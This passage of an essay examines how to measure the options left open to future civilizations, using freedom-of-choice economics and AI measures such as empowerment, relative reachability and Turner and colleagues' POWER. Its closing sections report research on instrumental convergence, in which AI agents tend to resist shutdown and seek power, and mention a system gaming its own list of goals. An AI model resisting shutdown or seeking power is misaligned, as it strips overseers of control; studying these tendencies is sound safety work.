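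Human interests rule out many ways of dividing up possible futures. Nearly everyone would count two federations that differ only in the colour of their flags as the same future, and would count a federation and a dictatorship as different ones. But people can still reasonably draw the lines in different places within these limits. A constitutional lawyer may distinguish three kinds of world state, while a herder who hopes for a pastoral society may see all three as one government that would fence in his pasture.

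A further difficulty is that interests change over long periods. A strategist in 1700 would hardly have distinguished futures by how much carbon dioxide their air contained, so a plan that closed off every future with a stable climate might not have shortened her list of options. If optionality is supposed to protect later generations from our ignorance, dividing futures according to present interests builds some of that ignorance into the measure.

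### Futures that vary by degree

Many differences between futures are continuous. Population, temperature and the distance a civilization spreads into space can all take any value within a range. Counting these values can't show which of two plans leaves a wider range open, because every range contains infinitely many values and, in the mathematical sense, a narrow range contains just as many as a wide one. To compare the ranges, an evaluator needs a *measure* in the mathematician's sense, a rule that gives each range a size, as length does for lines and volume does for solids.

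The length of a range of futures depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a civilization will eventually settle a sphere around the Sun. One treaty leaves open any radius from 0 to 6 light years, and another leaves open any radius from 5 to 10. Measured by radius, the first leaves a range of 6 and the second a range of 5. Measured by volume, which grows with the cube of the radius, the first leaves 6³ = 216 units and the second leaves 10³ − 5³ = 875. The futures are the same in both cases, and radius and volume are both physical quantities, free of ethical terms. As with lists, a range is at least as large, on every measure, as any range that lies wholly inside it. When neither range contains the other, someone can always make either one the larger by choosing a scale that stretches the part belonging only to it.

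Philosophers of probability know this problem from the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Suppose all we know about a cube is that its side is between 0 and 2 centimetres. If we spread our probability evenly over the possible lengths, the chance that the side is shorter than 1 centimetre is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the possible volumes, from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, the same principle makes that chance 1/8.

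This problem may be worse for optionality than for probability. Someone who wants the right probability can find out how the cubes were made, or measure a thousand of them, but no observation could show whether there is as much choice between a radius of 5 and a radius of 6 as there is between 0 and 1. An evaluator could instead weight futures by their probability, but that would need its own defence.

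### What an agent can sense

Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics have turned remaining options into quantities that a program can calculate, so it is easy to see where the grain enters. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, study *empowerment*, which they hoped could guide an organism or a robot that has no specific goal. It is the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions to its own later sensor readings:

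empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's next sequence of actions, and S is its sensor reading afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, which is how many bits of information the reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, regardless of how it actually chooses them.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that if every action has one certain outcome, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. It therefore ranks situations just as a simple count of outcomes does, with the agent's sensors determining which outcomes count as different. In a maze of 100 cells, where the agent takes five steps and senses only its own position, scores run from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and 46 reachable cells.

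Salge and colleagues describe an experiment that isolates the effect of an agent's sensors. The agent moves around a grid and can push a box that starts in the middle. If it senses only its own position, every starting point has the same empowerment. If it also senses the position of the box, starting points near the box score higher, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. The agent's actions can produce the same states of the world in both versions, so the scores differ only because of its ability to tell those states apart.

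Sensors can also be too fine. If an agent could sense every action it had ever taken, each sequence of actions would produce a different reading. With five possible actions and five steps there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, so every cell in the maze would have the same score, about 11.6 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" and describe the choice of a suitable resolution as an open research question. Choosing the resolution can also be a way of giving the agent a purpose. For example, they suggest that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

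When a quantity is continuous, the designer has to choose how to divide it into distinct outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues apply empowerment to a pole hinged on top of a moving cart, which the agent can push left or right ten times before it observes the pole's angle. They first divide the angle into 101 equal bins. An agent that acts to keep its empowerment high then balances the pole without being told to. The designer could instead use 101 equal bins for the height of the pole's tip. If the original bins cover the half circle through which the pole can fall, this change would merge about nine of the angle bins around the upright position into one. It would take a new calculation to find out whether the agent would still balance the pole.

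They report a related effect with a robot dog that tilts its head and measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. Knowing whether a book is there raises the dog's empowerment, but the size of the increase depends on how the experimenters divide up the tilts and the distance readings.

Later work keeps this structure. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the result changes if an agent chooses to consider only part of its sensor input. In 2025, *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* restated the definition in the same terms, from an agent's actions to its sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a matrix that selects which components of the future state the agent seeks to control. It also adds random noise to the readings so that the score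 for a continuous state stays finite. Like the bins, the noise determines how many states the agent can distinguish, with less noise allowing it to distinguish more.

This dependence on sensors is reasonable for an animal, because its body fixes its senses and a difference it can never notice is arguably not an option for it. But what a civilization notices depends on its instruments, archives and statistical offices, so on this measure it could gain options by keeping better records and lose them by closing an archive, even if the futures it could bring about stayed the same.

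### What a designer writes down

Another measure takes its grain from a designer's description of the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop artificial agents from causing needless damage while they carry out a task, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

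penalty = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′; s) − R(c; s), 0)

S is the set of all states in the description, and |S| is their number. R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x, which in the simplest case is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. The current state is c, and s′ is a baseline, such as the state the agent would be in had it done nothing instead of its last action. In the simplest case, the penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach from c.

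They test relative reachability in small simulated worlds. In one, a box blocks the agent's path, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner where nobody can recover it. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, treats every irreversible move alike, and the agent takes the short route. With relative reachability, it takes a longer route and leaves the box where it can still be moved. This is good evidence that counting lost states can capture how serious a loss is, at least when the designer has listed the states sensibly.

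Their two-vase example shows how much the penalty depends on the list of states. Each vase is either intact or broken, which gives four states. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach the two states in which it is intact, so the penalty is 2/4. The penalty for breaking the second vase is the same. If the designer also records which of three shelves the first vase stands on, and the agent can move it freely between them while it is intact, the first vase has four possible conditions and the second has two, which makes eight states. Breaking the first vase now puts six of the eight out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4, while the penalty for breaking the second is 4/8. An agent that had to break one of them would break the second, only because the designer had described the first in more detail.

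Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights have limits, because people often care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They suggest adding weights that an agent could learn from human feedback. They also say that the exact calculation becomes impractical outside very small worlds, so a usable version might rely on a representative selection of states. Whoever selected those states would also be deciding how finely to distinguish one future from another.

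Some researchers have tried to get away from states by counting the goals a person could achieve. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show why that is attractive. An assistant that maximised a user's empowerment could prefer an interface that gave her broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal she might have, even if another interface would let her achieve every one of those goals. They compare empowerment with a measure of power that Heitzig had developed with a colleague, Potham:

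power = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

The sum is over a chosen list of goals. C(g) is the chance that the person would achieve goal g if she pursued it, with an optional discount for delay. The exponent ζ is at least 1. In simulated random environments, empowerment and power were correlated, but the same state scored highest on both measures only about half the time.

This deals with the sand in the desert, but the measure still depends on how finely the goals are divided. If each option in Plans A and B is a goal that the civilization would certainly achieve if it tried, every C(g) is 1 and the measure is the logarithm of the number of goals. Plan A scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits and Plan B scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Splitting the world state into three constitutional goals raises Plan B to log₂ 5, or about 2.32, above Plan A. The measure ignores unreachable goals, but these three are reachable. Ruiz-Serra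 and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective for an AI system, and they mention a companion manuscript on how a system that maximises such a measure can game the choice of its own list of goals.

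## Deciding whether bad futures count

Suppose one person regards all three of her options as wonderful, and another regards all three of his as dismal. The simple count gives both a score of 3. Amartya Sen, who made this comparison, found it odd to conclude that the two are equally free.

Plans A and B raise the same problem. On the original list of futures, Plan A leads 4 to 3 only because it leaves a dictatorship (D) possible. An evaluator can exclude the dictatorship by setting g(x), the term that determines whether an option counts, to 0 for D. Other evaluators may want to exclude more futures.

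| Evaluator's view | Futures left out | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every future counts | None | 4 | 3 |
| Dictatorship is not worth keeping possible | D | 3 | 3 |
| World government is too dangerous and pastoral life too poor | D, W, P | 3 | 1 |
| Every industrial society ends in disaster | All except P | 0 | 1 |

All four evaluators divide the futures the same way and give equal weight to each one they count. Economists have looked for a general rule for what to count that would not depend on one evaluator's tastes.

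### Rules for leaving options out

Robert Sugden and the political philosopher Peter Jones proposed the most influential rule in 1982. They held that an option adds to a person's freedom only if it is significant, meaning that a reasonable person in her position might prefer it to the alternatives. As Cote reconstructs the test, the evaluator ignores the person's own tastes, lists the preferences that reasonable people in the same circumstances might have, and excludes an option only if none of those people would rank it first. A preference must be more than consistent to count as reasonable. Dreading pain on Tuesdays more than pain on Wednesdays may be consistent, but it makes no sense to anyone else, so the evaluator leaves it off the list.

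In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu turned this test into a ranking that gives a set one point for each option that some reasonable person would rank first in it. Suppose that reasonable people fall into five camps, each with a different favourite among F1, F2, F3, W and P, and that none of them prefers the dictatorship to a federation. Plans A and B then score 3 each.

Cote points out that, absurdly, gaining an excellent option can lower a plan's score. Suppose a discovery makes a new future possible under Plan A, and all five camps prefer it to every other option. It is now the only option that any reasonable person would rank first, so Plan A's score falls from 3 to 1, the same as for a civilization with no choice at all, even though all the old options remain open. This is especially awkward for a strategist like MacAskill, who wants to keep options open so that society can reach a future close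 to the best.

In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, the economists Puppe and Xu call an option *essential* in a set if removing it would leave less freedom. This definition can't serve as a test by itself, because an evaluator must already know which removals reduce freedom. Puppe and Xu describe several ways to identify the essential options. One is to use the list of reasonable preferences. Another suits an agent who can't rank the alternatives but can tell whether each is at least as good as the status quo. For this agent, the essential options are those at least as good as the status quo, or all of them if none is. A strategist who thinks that a dictatorship and a pastoral society would both be worse than today's world would score Plan A at 3 and Plan B at 2. But if every future still open were worse than today's world, she would have to count them all, including the dictatorship.

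To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu pool them, find the options that are essential in the pool, and count how many of these each set contains. They prove that a short list of axioms implies this rule. The rule works well for the excellent future, which is the only essential option in the pool, so Plan A scores 1 with that future and 0 without it.

However, the rule can rank plans in a circle. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with six options, which fits futures quite naturally. Suppose one plan leaves open only a well-run federation, another leaves open three badly run federations with different faults, and a third leaves open W and P. Everyone prefers the well-run federation to the faulty ones, but people disagree about which fault is least serious, and some prefer W or P to any federation. The comparisons come out as follows:

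- The three faulty federations beat W and P by 3 to 2.
- W and P beat the well-run federation by 2 to 1.
- The well-run federation beats the three faulty ones by 1 to 0, because nobody would choose them once it is available.

Each plan loses to one of the others, so a strategist can't pick a best one. Puppe and Xu find that their rule avoids such cycles only under very restrictive conditions.

Cote blames Jones and Sugden's use of preferences for the trouble with the excellent future. A preference only ranks one option above another, so an option's status depends on what else is available. He proposes a standard of approval that an option passes or fails regardless of the alternatives, and he bases it on how we hold people responsible. We excuse someone for telling a white lie if the alternative was a broken arm, but not if it was a free holiday in New Zealand. The broken arm fails Cote's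 test, and the holiday passes because nobody who turned it down could claim that she had no real choice.

His first ranking counts the approved options and breaks ties by the total number of options. If the evaluator approves every future except the dictatorship, Plans A and B tie at 3, and Plan A wins the tie-break only because it has the dictatorship as a fourth option.

Cote gives up this version for a different reason. He finds it implausible that no number of slightly worse options could make up for losing one approved option. He instead grades each option from 0 to 1, according to the share of relevant situations in which its availability would make the chooser responsible. A bad option then adds less than a good one but never subtracts.

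The standard is more plausible for persons than for civilizations. Cote can appeal to a society's shared practice of blaming and excusing, and he expects fairly wide agreement on such coarse judgments. But people who live centuries apart may excuse very different things. A generation that values political freedom above all might excuse a war whose only alternative was permanent dictatorship, while a generation that has lived through such a war might not.

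### Whether worthless options add freedom

These rules all assume that bad options should count for less. The philosopher Charles Taylor defended that assumption by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had abolished religion, but London had far more traffic lights per head than Tirana. If we count only how many actions a government obstructs, Albania might come out as the freer country, because people stop at traffic lights every day and most pray less often. Taylor thought this ridiculous, since religion matters to people in a way that crossing a junction without delay does not. Sen and the philosopher Richard Arneson also think that a measure of freedom must reflect how much options are worth to people. On the simplest version of this view, freedom matters because it lets people do things worth doing, so an option that nobody has reason to take adds no freedom.

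The political philosopher Will Kymlicka accepts that only important options matter and concludes that we don't need to total them. If Britain does better than Albania because religious liberty is important, we can defend religious liberty directly. Adding up the important liberties and calling the sum "freedom" contributes nothing to the argument. A strategist who followed this reasoning would list the futures worth keeping, protect them, and give up the idea of optionality.

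Carter rejects this conclusion because he thinks freedom also has non-specific value. In his view, liberals want people to have specific freedoms, such as freedom of religion, and also a good amount of freedom overall, and a measure of overall freedom has to count dismal options like any others. According to Cote, Carter also doubts that anyone can say that nobody could value a given option.

This last argument supports something weaker than counting all options equally. Our judgments about options are fallible, which is a good reason to keep an option that looks worthless but might turn out well. But that reason weakens as the evidence against the option grows. We have had many chances to learn what slavery is like, and a slave society is too unlikely to prove a wise choice for it to count as much as a federation. Someone who values open futures as a hedge against error should give some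 weight to most of them and very little to a few.

Cote tries to accommodate both sides by arguing that the quality of a person's options affects how valuable her freedom is, but not how much of it she has. People dispute whether more freedom is always better, other things being equal, and a measure that gave higher scores to better options would settle part of this dispute by definition. He therefore wants one measure of the extent of freedom, which ignores the quality of options, and another of its intrinsic value, meaning the value freedom has apart from helping people get what they want.

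Sen (1987) provided a basis for this distinction. In *Freedom of Choice*, he notes that standard economics judges a consumer's opportunities only by the best bundle of goods she can afford. If every other bundle disappeared, economists would say that she was as well off as before. Sen replies that this may be right about her interests, but it doesn't follow that she is as free as before. He treats the extent of freedom, its importance for well-being and its relevance to the social good as separate questions.

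Cote follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argues that freedom has intrinsic value because choosing makes people responsible for how their lives go, and more responsible when they could have lived in more ways. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues against this view in two steps. If you have one orange and someone offers you a choice between it and two perfect duplicates, you gain nothing you could rationally care about. If one duplicate then rots and the other dries out, you still have three options and none has improved, so you gain nothing in this step either. You now have one good option and two bad ones, so adding bad options to a good one adds no value. Gustafsson concludes that freedom has no intrinsic value, since otherwise every extra option would add some.

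Cote rejects both steps, arguing that even a choice between identical oranges makes you responsible for a tiny difference in how your life goes, and that you are responsible for a larger one if the oranges differ. People do make irrational choices, and someone who avoids them may take pride in that. This seems a fair defence of placing a small value on a choice among oranges, but it is harder to accept for a civilization. A society that could have become a tyranny and chose not to may deserve credit, but few people would keep a tyranny possible so that their descendants could take pride in avoiding it.

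Garnett also argues that liberals who want to be neutral between conceptions of the good should rank opportunity sets at least partly by counting options, regardless of how good those options are.

A strategist who adopted Cote's distinction would have two numbers for each plan. The first measures extent alone, so the dictatorship counts fully, and Plan A leads 4 to 3 if she sets diversity aside. The second measures value, so the dictatorship counts for little. The first number is value-neutral, since she can calculate it without judging any future, but she can't choose a plan from it alone, because Cote doesn't claim that the larger extent is worth more once quality is considered.

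### Bad futures that nobody would choose

Foster explains that whether an extra option can hurt depends on who does the choosing. Many economists think it can't, since the chooser may ignore it. Foster assumes that a person controls the selection from her opportunity set and can predict what she will pick. If nature picked at random instead, adding an option of below-average quality would make her prospects worse. If a mortal enemy picked, additional options could only harm her. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert for the point that Pattanaik and Xu's theorem also assumes full control, so that no undesirable option can come about by accident.

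Suppose each of the three federations in Plan A has a value of 10 and the dictatorship has a value of −50. The table shows what the civilization can expect if it leaves the dictatorship open as an option and if it closes that option.

| Who selects the future | Dictatorship open | Dictatorship closed |
|---|---|---|
| The civilization, with full control | 10 | 10 |
| Nature, with equal chances | −5 | 10 |
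| An enemy | −50 | 10 |

Civilizations rarely have full control over their futures. Few would vote for permanent tyranny, but it could arrive by coup, by conquest, or through a series of emergency powers that nobody repealed. So a strategist who counts a possible dictatorship as a remaining option mistakes a danger for a choice. Counting extinction would be the same mistake. On a simple count that included it, a vaccine that made a deadly pandemic impossible would lower the civilization's score by removing a possible future.

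Whether a bad future counts could depend on how it becomes possible. People who can dissolve a government have a choice in a sense that people exposed to a pandemic do not. An option is by definition a future that someone can bring about, so an accident that nobody could cause or prevent doesn't count. But the definition still includes futures that a small group could bring about, such as a coup, even if the people who would live in them couldn't choose them.

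Dictatorship and extinction raise a further problem because they can end all later choice. Suppose the civilization in Plan A chooses now between a federation and a permanent dictatorship. If it chooses a federation, it can decide in a century which of the three tax systems to adopt. Counting complete courses of history gives the same four options as before, so the dictatorship still adds a point today. But in a century the civilization would have three options if it had become a federation and one if it had become a dictatorship. If the chance of dictatorship is p, the expected number of options at that time is

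3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p

With p at 10%, closing off the dictatorship now would leave today's generation with 3 options instead of 4, and would raise the number that the generation a century later could expect from 2.8 to 3. Whether the dictatorship counts as an option or as a loss depends on which generation's choices we measure.

Extinction makes the later score harder to define. Ord described extinction as eliminating every possibility but one, which suggests a later score of 1, the same as for a dictatorship. But after extinction nobody is left to bring anything about, which suggests 0. Foster's framework does not help, because it ranks only sets that contain at least one option.

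An evaluator could exclude any future that ends later choice. This rule contains no ethical words, and it would exclude both permanent tyranny and extinction. It would also exclude futures that many people admire. If the pastoral society had lost its industrial knowledge for good, it would be as hard to leave as the dictatorship, and excluding both gives 3 for Plan A and 2 for Plan B. A strict version of the rule would exclude a society that had found a way of life so good that its members bound their descendants to keep it. Admirers of that society would object that a search for the best future should be allowed to end when it succeeds.

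### When later generations would not correct course

Advocates of optionality often argue that civilization should continue even if we can't tell whether its future will be good, because our descendants can judge the matter better and stop if they need to, whereas extinction is irreversible. The value of leaving this decision to them is an *option value*.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine how the argument applies to one decision, whether to settle space. Settlement could multiply happy lives, but it could also multiply suffering. Leaving the choice to later generations helps only if they would choose better than we would. They might have better values, understand better what settlement would be like, or be more willing and able to act on moral reasons. To refrain from settling, they would also have to resist strong economic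 incentives and make sure that no single group set out on its own. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that later generations would have to pass a fairly high threshold on all these counts, so a little moral progress would not be enough.

The larger difficulty is that a civilization thoughtful and unselfish enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably settle it decently. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers, such as an AI system with goals unlike ours, and these rulers would settle space anyway.

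Suppose survival leads with equal probability to a good future worth 10 or a bad one worth −10, and that stopping is worth 0. Without any option to stop, survival has an expected value of 0. If our descendants would stop in the bad future, the expected value rises to 5, and the whole increase is option value. If only the people in the good future could stop, they would have no reason to, and the expected value would stay at 0.

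Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that reality lies between these cases, because in some futures our descendants would be good enough to use the option. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9 in arbitrary units, and the option value is 0.07. They still favour reducing the risk of extinction, mostly for other reasons. For example, they think that future agents are more likely to share some of our values than to want the opposite, and that efforts to prevent extinction often also promote peace and international coordination.

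A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, collects several versions of the objection. One comes from Lukas Gloor, who writes about cause prioritization for people who care most about preventing suffering. He says that leaving moral philosophy to our descendants ensures that they act on a suffering-focused view "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". He argues that if careful and compassionate people control the future, most bad outcomes will already be ruled out. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible before such people can gain control. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle other star systems before they have reflected together, the distances might prevent them from coordinating later.

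Gloor still thinks option value has some value, because some risks will remain even after a long period of reflection, and our descendants may learn things that change which risks seem worst. He also points out that if many people come to hold an optimistic moral view after reflection, the future is probably better by the standards of that view than it looks to us now. He thinks these reasons make reducing extinction risk noticeably, but not overwhelmingly, more important.

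One reader of the post asked for a different title, because the objection concerns option value as a reason to prevent extinction and doesn't count against keeping options open in general. That seems right, and it matters for the proposals that strategists made in 2026. A clause that forces states to reauthorise a treaty operates while people can still change course, so the objection barely applies to it. Another reader suggested that preventing bad forms of lock-in is good whether we expect the future to be good or bad. The post's author replied that an undesirable lock-in might still prevent something worse.

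Another reader doubted that human control and careful reflection are enough, because many people have values the reader finds horrifying, including a wish for harsh retribution. On this view, the argument works best when the person making it is the one whose options stay open, since humanity as a whole might use its options quite differently.

The objection also affects how to count the options inside a bad future. The rulers of a dictatorship could in principle restore free elections, so by the usual definition that option is still open. If the evaluator counts it, a dictatorship with powerful rulers may seem to have kept most of humanity's futures available. The evaluator could instead exclude options that those in power will never take. But the same rule would exclude dictatorship from the options of a secure federation whose citizens would never choose it, along with every other future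 they firmly reject. The count would then depend on predictions about what people will want, and a civilization with settled preferences would have almost no options.

### Excluding only what every view rejects

A strategist who tries to avoid controversy by excluding only futures that every view rejects must still decide which views to include. If she includes every view that anyone holds, she can exclude almost nothing. She could not exclude even dictatorship, because would-be dictators and their followers favour it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that people who think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness may oppose settling space even if happiness would greatly outweigh suffering, because the total amount of suffering would still grow. Some of these people may prefer extinction to such a future.

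She could instead count only the preferences that a reasonable person might have, as Jones and Sugden propose. This would exclude caring which day of the week one's pain falls on, but not wanting order under a strong ruler. That wish is easy to understand, and many people have preferred security to political rights. To exclude the dictatorship, she would need a stricter sense of "reasonable" that requires some respect for other people's freedom, and somebody would have to decide whose views qualify.

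A unanimity rule does exclude some futures, such as one in which everyone suffers without relief and nobody benefits. But most plans don't differ in whether they leave such a future open, so excluding it rarely changes a comparison, and Plans A and B would still score 4 and 3.

"Rejects" is also ambiguous, since a view can reject a future by ranking it below another option or by finding it bad. Suppose F1's tax system is cheaper to run than F2's and just as fair, so everyone prefers F1. Every view then ranks F2 below F1, but nobody thinks F2 is a bad future. Suppose every view also ranks the dictatorship below a federation. If the strategist excludes whatever every view ranks below some other option, Plan A keeps only F1 and F3 and loses to Plan B, 2 to 3. If she excludes only what every view finds bad, F2 stays on the list and the plans tie at 3.

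Even if everyone agreed on which futures to exclude, a problem would remain, because an excluded future gets a weight of 0. A plan that leaves three federations possible would score the same as one that leaves those three federations and also universal, endless suffering possible. The strategist could give the terrible future a negative weight, but then the total would no longer measure how much choice there is. A civilization with three good futures and one terrible one could score below a civilization with a single possible future.

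It seems better to measure the range of acceptable futures separately from the risk of terrible ones. MacAskill's *Viatopia* similarly lists very low catastrophic risk apart from optionality. The two goals will sometimes conflict. For example, a federation strong enough to leave F3 open might also have an army that could seize power. People who all agree that permanent tyranny is terrible might still disagree about how much extra risk of it to accept to keep F3 open.

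## Weighting futures by likelihood and by the purposes they serve

How much risk of tyranny a civilization should accept to keep F3 open depends partly on how likely anyone is to want F3. On an instrumental view, options matter because people will choose among them later, when they know more about what they want. An option's value then depends on how likely people are to want it and how badly they may want it, so an option that nobody will ever want is worth nothing. This view suits strategists like MacAskill. It replaces the equal weights of the simple count with weights based on beliefs about what later generations will value.

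### Choosing before anyone knows what they want

Foster uses the case of Jill, a new graduate, to explain when options a person does not choose can still be worth something to her. If Jill knows she prefers civil engineering to teaching, she loses nothing when teaching becomes unavailable. If she might come to prefer either, keeping both protects her from being left with only the one she likes less. The economist David Kreps analysed this preference for flexibility in 1979. On his account, extra options have value because a person picks a set of options while still uncertain, and will know more when she later picks from within it.

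Kenneth Arrow used the same idea to build a measure in 1995. According to Foster, he thought that "the notion of freedom must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences", and also that a useful measure has to rank every pair of sets. His measure is the expected value of the best option:

U(A) = Σⱼ pⱼ · max uⱼ(x)

The sum runs over the preferences j that the chooser might end up with, where pⱼ is the probability of preference j and uⱼ(x) is the value of option x according to that preference. The maximum is over all options x in the set A. So the evaluator finds the best option for each possible preference and then averages the values of those options, weighted by probability.

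Foster illustrates this with Kamala, a Bollywood fan who on some nights wants dancing and dislikes fights, and on other nights wants the reverse. Three films have these values for her:

| Film | Dance mood | Fight mood |
|---|---|---|
| w | 5 | −5 |
| y | 0 | 0 |
| z | −3 | 3 |

If the moods are equally likely, each film on its own scores 0. Films w and z together score (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Adding y to that pair leaves the score at 4, because Kamala will have something better to watch in either mood.

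The example breaks independence from shared options, one of the axioms behind the counting theorem. Films w and z tie when each is the only one available, but adding y to each set gives {w, y} a score of 2.5 and {z, y} a score of 1.5. How much an option adds therefore depends on what else is in the set, as it seemed to with the train and the coloured cars.

Film y is worthless here only because Kamala will know her mood before she chooses. Sen considered the case where she has to choose before she knows it. Then y is the only film that never disappoints her, and a cautious chooser who wanted the best worst case would pick it, since its worst value is 0 and z's is −3. A civilization could be in the same position if competition or technology forced it to commit before it had worked out what it valued. A compromise future that is nobody's favourite might then be well worth keeping, although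 Arrow's measure would assign it no value.

The measure also requires comparing how much people with different preferences would gain from getting what they want. Because the formula multiplies each probability by a value, doubling all of Kamala's values in her fight mood changes the comparison just as much as doubling the weight of that mood. A strategist would have to judge how much a generation that longed for the pastoral society would gain from it, compared with how much a generation that longed for a world state would gain from a world state. Foster notes that the measure works only if people can agree on both the values and the probabilities.

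Arrow's formula also treats the probabilities of future preferences as fixed, whatever options are open. Cote argues that an important part of the value of freedom is that it helps people learn what they want, which he calls its diagnostic value. If he is right, a plan that lets pastoral communities exist alongside federations could change later generations' preferences for the better. To account for this, a strategist would have to forecast how people's values respond to the options they have, which is much harder than assigning probabilities to a fixed list of preferences.

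### When the simple count gives the right answer

The simple count is a special case of Arrow's measure. Foster shows this by assuming that all strict orderings of the options are equally likely and that an option's value is the number of options it is at least as good as. With n options, the best has a value of n and the worst has a value of 1. Arrow's measure then ranks sets by their number of options, because sets of the same size tie by symmetry and adding an option always raises the score.

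The exact score is easy to work out. Line up all n options from worst to best, and suppose that a plan keeps k of them open. The k open options divide the n − k closed ones into k + 1 groups: those below the worst open option, those between one open option and the next, and those above the best. Since every arrangement is equally likely, each group has (n − k)/(k + 1) members on average. The best open option therefore has that many closed options above it on average, and its expected score is

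n − (n − k)/(k + 1) = k(n + 1)/(k + 1)

With the six futures in Plans A and B, Plan A keeps four open and scores 4 × 7/5 = 5.6, while Plan B keeps three open and scores 3 × 7/4 = 5.25. Plan A ranks first by both measures, but its lead is a third by the simple count and less than 7% by this score. Each further option adds less than the one before, with scores of 3.5, 4.67, 5.25, 5.6, 5.83 and 6 for one to six options.

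Foster thinks this derivation shows how unrealistic the assumptions behind the count are, and the example supports him. If all orderings are equally likely, later generations have a one-in-four chance of preferring the dictatorship to all three federations, and a one-in-three chance of ranking the pastoral society between two particular federations that differ only in how they share tax revenue.

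A more plausible belief might be that the dictatorship is always worst, that the federations are equally good, and that every ranking of federation, world state and pastoral society is equally likely. Suppose the best of these three kinds scores 3, the next 2 and the last 1. Apart from the dictatorship, Plan A offers only federations, so its expected score is 2. Plan B offers all three kinds, so it always includes the best and scores 3. Plan B would still win if the strategist thought this belief only fairly likely. If we double the scores under this belief, so that the best possible result is 6 under both beliefs, Plan A wins only when she gives more than 85% probability to the other belief, that all orderings are equally likely.

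The second belief also partly solves the problem of how finely to divide futures. Dividing the federations into a hundred tax systems leaves Plan A at 2, because the extra variants are never better than the ones it already has. On the first belief, splitting the world state into three constitutional types raises n to 8 and puts Plan B ahead, by 7.5 to 7.2. An evaluator who asks what futures are for can ignore differences that nobody will care about, but she has to specify which differences those are.

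Even if she still believes that all orderings are equally likely, she has to decide how much better one future is than another. If only the very best future is worth anything, a plan's expected value is the chance that it includes that future, which is k/n, so Plan A scores 4/6 and Plan B 3/6. These scores have the same ratio as the simple count, with Plan A ahead by a third. If instead all the futures are equally good except for one terrible one, any plan with at least two options includes a good one, and the plans tie. MacAskill's hope of reaching something close to the best possible future points towards the first scale. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid disaster would be closer to the second, on which a fourth future adds no value.

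### Average attainable value

AI researchers have developed a close counterpart to Arrow's measure to answer a different question. Some suspect that AI agents with very different goals would tend to behave alike, for example by resisting shutdown, because certain things help with almost any goal. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to make it precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by defining power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

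They work with Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A goal is a function R that assigns a reward to every state. They define the power of being in state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards if it pursued the goal R perfectly. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over a probability distribution of goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. Like Arrow's measure, POWER takes the best attainable result for each possible goal and averages over the goals.

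Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number, evenly spread between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave, such as shutdown, has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. If it can settle in one state but can visit the other only on every second step, its POWER is about 0.58 if it hardly discounts the future.

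In general, a choice among k permanent states scores k/(k + 1). If we treat each future in the two plans as a permanent state, Plan A scores 4/5 and Plan B 3/4. These are the earlier scores of 5.6 and 5.25 divided by 7. The two methods agree because independent random rewards make all orderings of the futures equally likely.

POWER improves on empowerment, the measure based on what an agent can sense, in at least one respect that matters for long-term plans. Turner and colleagues describe two environments in which an agent has the same empowerment. In one, the agent can choose its middle states and its final state independently, and in the other it can't. POWER is higher in the first environment for most goals. Similarly, a civilization has more choice if deciding how to live during the next thousand years doesn't also decide where it will end up.

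### What "most goals" assumes

The scores above depend on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if an agent cares only about being shut down, shutdown is the state with the most POWER. So they look for results that hold for "most" goals, whatever the starting distribution.

They take any distribution of goals and form every version of it that reshuffles the rewards among the states. They then compare how many versions give each of two states more POWER. They prove that if the options open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, at least as many versions favour the first state as the second, because every version that favours the second has a partner, with the labels swapped, that favours the first.

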